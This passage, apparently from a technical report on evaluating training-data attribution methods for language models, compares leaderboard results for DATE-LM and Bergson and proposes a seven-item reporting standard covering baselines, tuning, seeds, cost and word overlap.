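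OpenDataVal, from 2023, covers the related problem of data valuation, which gives each training example one score for its effect on a model's overall performance. OpenDataVal therefore can't test whether a method explains a particular output.

DATE-LM standardises the data, the models and the final measurement for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Bergson runs on large models and has built-in commands for measuring LDS and recall. It is the most active of these tools. It first appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, in October 2025, and Quirke and colleagues released version 2.4.0 on 21 October 2026.

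Bergson's documentation now includes a leaderboard for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. The table shows some of its results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows the extra increase in a query's loss when the model is retrained without a method's top 1% of examples rather than without randomly chosen ones. ASTRA, a 2025 method, refines EK-FAC's estimate of the inverse Hessian step by step.

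| Method | LDS | Extra rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.931 (0.925–0.936) | 0.100 (0.090–0.112) |
| EK-FAC with ASTRA | 0.685 (0.664–0.702) | 0.077 (0.066–0.089) |
| SOURCE | 0.473 (0.446–0.498) | 0.071 (0.060–0.084) |
| EK-FAC | 0.454 (0.426–0.479) | 0.070 (0.058–0.082) |
| TrackStar, no optimiser correction | 0.276 (0.252–0.299) | 0.045 (0.036–0.055) |
| BM25 | 0.220 (0.185–0.252) | 0.062 (0.048–0.076) |
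| GradSim | 0.156 (0.131–0.181) | 0.021 (0.016–0.027) |
| TRAK, eight models | 0.138 (0.111–0.165) | 0.032 (0.024–0.040) |
| Embedding search, Qwen3 8B | 0.132 (0.093–0.169) | 0.049 (0.038–0.061) |

BM25, a word-matching method, beats TRAK and GradSim on both measures. A paper that compared a new method only with those two could report the best results on this test even if the method did worse than BM25.

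EK-FAC's LDS is twice BM25's, but removing its top examples raises the loss only slightly more than removing BM25's, and the intervals largely overlap. BM25 probably finds many of the most influential passages but ranks the rest badly, which lowers only its LDS. The queries are passages of held-out text, so BM25 probably has more words to match than it would with a short question.

The table doesn't give the damping, the compute, or whether the retrained models shared a seed with the original, though MAGIC's 0.931 suggests they did. Even results from the same team are hard to compare across tables. Four months earlier, for example, Quirke and colleagues had reported an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC on a different GPT-2 run.

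### From scores to a leaderboard entry

DATE-LM's test of pretraining data selection supplies a pool of passages, reference examples and two checkpoints of a partly trained model. A researcher who enters a new gradient method has to return one score per passage. Any other method that produces these scores can also enter, regardless of how it works.

DATE-LM then turns the scores into a training set. It normalises each passage's score $s_i$, adds random noise $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution, and keeps the 100,000 passages with the highest values of

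$$s_i + T g_i$$

The temperature $T$ controls how varied the selection is. When $T$ is close to zero, the rule picks the top scores, and when $T$ is very large, the choice is nearly random. The researcher tries temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

For each temperature, the researcher trains a supplied checkpoint on the selected passages, then reports the best result. The compute required can be roughly estimated from running times given by Jiao and colleagues. Scoring the pool with GradSim took about 80 GPU-hours (10 hours on eight GPUs), and each training run took 12. A similar method would need about 128 GPU-hours for one checkpoint and 256 for both. BM25 would need little more than the 48 GPU-hours of training per checkpoint.

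The filtering task takes much less work. DATE-LM supplies models already fine-tuned on the mixture of safe and unsafe conversations, so the researcher only has to score about 10,000 conversations and check how high the unsafe ones rank.

To publish a result, the researcher fills in a web form with the method's name, a link, the results and the file of attribution scores. The software checks for obvious errors, such as results below zero, and opens a pull request, which is a public proposal to change the leaderboard's files. A maintainer reviews the proposal before the new row appears.

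Anyone can easily check a filtering result by recalculating it from the score file and the labels. Checking a data-selection result would also require retraining the model.

The new row shows the method's type, the model and the results. DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* have no columns for compute, temperature, number of seeds or confidence intervals. For example, they don't show that GradSim used 11 times as much compute as random selection, which the paper does report.

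In July 2026, the leaderboard had six tables covering 17 methods, including random choice. All 17 methods came from the original paper, and only six were attribution methods by Jiao and colleagues' definition. TRAK, TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC were missing. The only other entry was a leftover row called "test", which scored 0.3 in every column and ranked above OpenAI's moderation tool.

There is little sign so far that DATE-LM has become a common test. The one later paper covered here that discusses it in detail, by Yu and colleagues, cites it as an existing benchmark but uses CATT and FTRACE for its own experiments. Other researchers may be using DATE-LM's data without submitting results.

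### Seven items for a reporting standard

Existing proposals and practices suggest a standard with seven items. Combining these items into one standard is this report's inference, and the table marks the items that go beyond what their sources propose or do.

| Item | Source | Fault it would have exposed | Fault it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated target: the behaviour, the change to the data, and the training that follows | Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* | Reading MAGIC's fixed-seed LDS as accuracy in general | EK-FAC run with almost no damping |
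| Baselines from random choice to the strongest affordable method | Jiao and colleagues for simple baselines; the full range is an inference | Integrated Influence compared with neither RepSim nor EK-FAC | A strong rival that researchers include but run badly |
| Equal tuning budgets | Jiao and colleagues for the selection temperature; applying it to every setting is an inference | EK-FAC's near-zero damping in the SOURCE comparison | An error in a rival's code |
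| Several seeds, with intervals | Vary and colleagues for seeds, Quirke and colleagues for intervals | Integrated Influence's lead of 0.736 to 0.728 counted as a success | A bad setting that lowers the score on every seed |
| Accuracy plotted against cost | Jiao and colleagues report both; the plot is an inference | Integrated Influence's unreported cost per query | A cheap rival that nobody ran |
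| Datasets with and without word overlap | Yu and colleagues | Treating BM25's perfect scores on CATT as typical | Retrieved documents that state a fact but didn't cause the answer |
| Released scores and retraining results | Vary and colleagues for retraining results, DATE-LM for scores | Uncertainty about how the Bayesian influence function paper calculated LDS | Unfavourable experiments left out of the paper |

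**The baselines** should follow a rule instead of a fixed list, because the strongest method changes. On Bergson's leaderboard, ASTRA raises EK-FAC's LDS from 0.454 to 0.685, so a paper that treats plain EK-FAC as the strongest influence function is already out of date. Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to exact differentiation through training that their budget allows. A paper could use the same rule to choose its strongest baseline, and also include random choice, BM25, either RepSim or an embedding search, and a classifier if the behaviour is visible in the documents.

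*DataDignity* compares its main method with the strongest retrieval baseline, which is more informative than showing a lead over a weak one. Across nine language models, average Recall@10 was 52.2% for the main method and 35.0% for the baseline. However, the main method was trained to match responses with documents, so a retrieval model trained on the same examples would be an even better comparison.

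**Equal tuning** of a setting can change a result even when that setting isn't part of the attribution method. Jiao and colleagues note that the paper introducing MATES didn't tune the selection temperature for GradSim, which may have lowered GradSim's score. When they tuned it for both methods, MATES led by 0.20 points on the early checkpoint and GradSim led by 0.13 on the later one.

The number of settings matters too, because the best of many noisy results tends to be too high. Suppose every setting is equally good and each measured LDS has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of five settings would score about 0.012 too high on average, and the best of 100 about 0.025 too high. A new method tested with 100 settings would therefore beat an equally good rival tested with five by about 0.013 on average. The real effect is usually smaller, since settings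 tested on the same retrained models share much of their error. Choosing the settings on separate queries and retrained models largely avoids the problem.

**Cost** is most useful next to accuracy, as Jiao and colleagues' filtering results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model show:

| Method | GPU-hours | Filtering score |
|---|---|---|
| GradDot | 1.25 | 0.550 |
| GradSim | 1.25 | 0.686 |
| LESS | 2.5 | 0.695 |
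| DataInf | 10 | 0.552 |
| EK-FAC | 12 | 0.609 |

GradSim was faster and more accurate than DataInf and EK-FAC, so there was no reason to use either on this task. LESS scored 0.009 higher than GradSim but took twice as long. RepSim scored 0.759 and needs only forward passes, so it would probably be faster and more accurate than all five.

Running times also depend on the code and the model. DataInf took ten times as long on this model as on Pythia, which is about the same size. A paper should therefore report the hardware, and list the time spent preparing the training data separately from the time each query takes. Queries are fast with TrackStar but slow with MAGIC.

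Testing for **word overlap** requires two datasets, one where the query and the correct documents share many words and one where they share few, because either alone favours some methods. If a method beats BM25 only on the low-overlap dataset, the paper can report that, and users who want to find ordinary statements of facts will know to try BM25 first. *DataDignity* similarly calls for tests that distinguish documents that support an answer from those that only share its topic or words.

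### Arguments for and against leaderboards

The best argument for a leaderboard is that it makes missing comparisons easier to see. Bergson's table shows that a new method has to beat BM25 as well as TRAK. Researchers also have less freedom to choose weak baselines, because the table already includes results for other methods.

This works only if the leaderboard is complete. DATE-LM's leaderboard table for the later pretraining checkpoint omits BM25, which tied with GradSim for second place in the paper. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would think GradSim had beaten every simple baseline except the EDU classifier.

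Small differences can also determine the ranking. On the early checkpoint, the paper averaged seven tasks and ranked RepSim fourth, while the leaderboard averages nine and ranks it first. MATES fell from first to fourth, partly because the leaderboard reports slightly lower results for it on the original seven tasks. RepSim leads GradSim by 46.00 to 45.98, a difference well within the variation between seeds, so the lead isn't evidence that RepSim is better. A leaderboard with uncertainty intervals could show such methods as tied.

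Public tests also encourage overfitting. DATE-LM's submitters calculate their own results, so they have the correct answers and can keep adjusting a method until it scores well. Maintainers could address this by hiding some queries and calculating the results themselves. Synthetic benchmarks make this easier. Bergson includes a generator for invented facts, and CATT can produce new datasets with chosen properties, so maintainers could use new facts for each round. That would catch methods fitted to particular facts, but not methods fitted to the way the generator writes.

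Readers can also mistake a leaderboard's results on one target for results on the whole problem. DATE-LM's fact-tracing table includes only altered facts, where BM25 does poorly. The FTRACE results, where BM25 leads by a wide margin, appear only in the paper's appendix, as do the results of retraining models without each method's top examples. A user who relied on the table to trace an ordinary fact would probably choose the wrong method.

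Compute is another source of bias. Jiao and colleagues report no results for EK-FAC and DataInf on the 8-billion-parameter model because they found that these methods needed too much memory or computation. A group with better hardware might be able to fill those gaps, and the missing results are not evidence of how accurate either method is.

Supplied checkpoints reduce this advantage mainly for methods that use only a finished model. MAGIC needs to control the whole training run, so a researcher would have to train the model again. That might be practical for filtering, where DATE-LM averages scores over 10 to 30 reference examples, because MAGIC could treat those examples as one query. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model took about 4 GPU-hours, so MAGIC would take 12 to 20 GPU-hours at three to five times that, not far from EK-FAC's 12. For fact tracing, every fact is a separate query,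 so MAGIC would need far more compute.

These problems are good reasons to show several targets and report compute, but they don't outweigh the benefit of having strong baselines in the same table. Bergson's leaderboard is the better example so far, since it includes intervals, simple baselines and two kinds of retraining test. It would be better still if it also reported seeds, settings and running times.

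### Could stored retraining results make strong comparisons routine?

With stored retraining results, a researcher can calculate a new method's LDS without training any models. Suppose a benchmark has $M$ training subsets, $N$ training examples and $Q$ queries. Let $A$ be an $M \times N$ table with a 1 wherever a subset contains an example and a 0 elsewhere, and let $T$ hold the method's $N \times Q$ attribution scores. All the predictions then come from one multiplication:

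$$P = A\,T$$

The researcher compares each column of $P$ with the stored outputs for that column's query. In Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 benchmark, $M$ is 400, $N$ is 4,656 and $Q$ is 481, so the multiplication takes about 900 million steps. A laptop can do this in around a second, whereas producing the stored outputs took 8,000 training runs.

The remaining work is computing the attribution scores, which should take seconds or minutes for BM25 on a dataset this small. Tuning EK-FAC's damping would not require retraining either, which removes the main reason for leaving it untuned.

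Releasing the scores would save later researchers even more work. The GPT-2 benchmark needs about 2.2 million scores per method, or 9 megabytes at four bytes each. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 2,000 queries, needs about 400 megabytes. With these files, researchers could recalculate a method's LDS, check its intervals or compare the method with a new one without running the old code.

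Stored baseline scores can also preserve old mistakes. A paper that copied Vary and colleagues' EK-FAC score would be comparing its method against EK-FAC run with near-zero damping. Storing retraining results is safer because researchers can use them to test the baseline with a better setting.

However, they are useful for only a narrow range of questions. Vary and colleagues' results cover random halves of the training data and one measured output per query. To study a different behaviour, a researcher would need the retrained models themselves, and 8,000 copies of GPT-2 at about 0.5 gigabytes each would take up 4 terabytes. Removal tests would still need new training runs. None of these results shows how methods compare on models much larger than GPT-2, which are of most practical interest.

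Within that range, a comparison with BM25, RepSim and a tuned EK-FAC could become routine. But reducing the compute required probably won't be enough, since researchers have often left out baselines that already needed little compute. Stored results would help mainly because reviewers could reasonably insist on a missing comparison that would take an afternoon to run.
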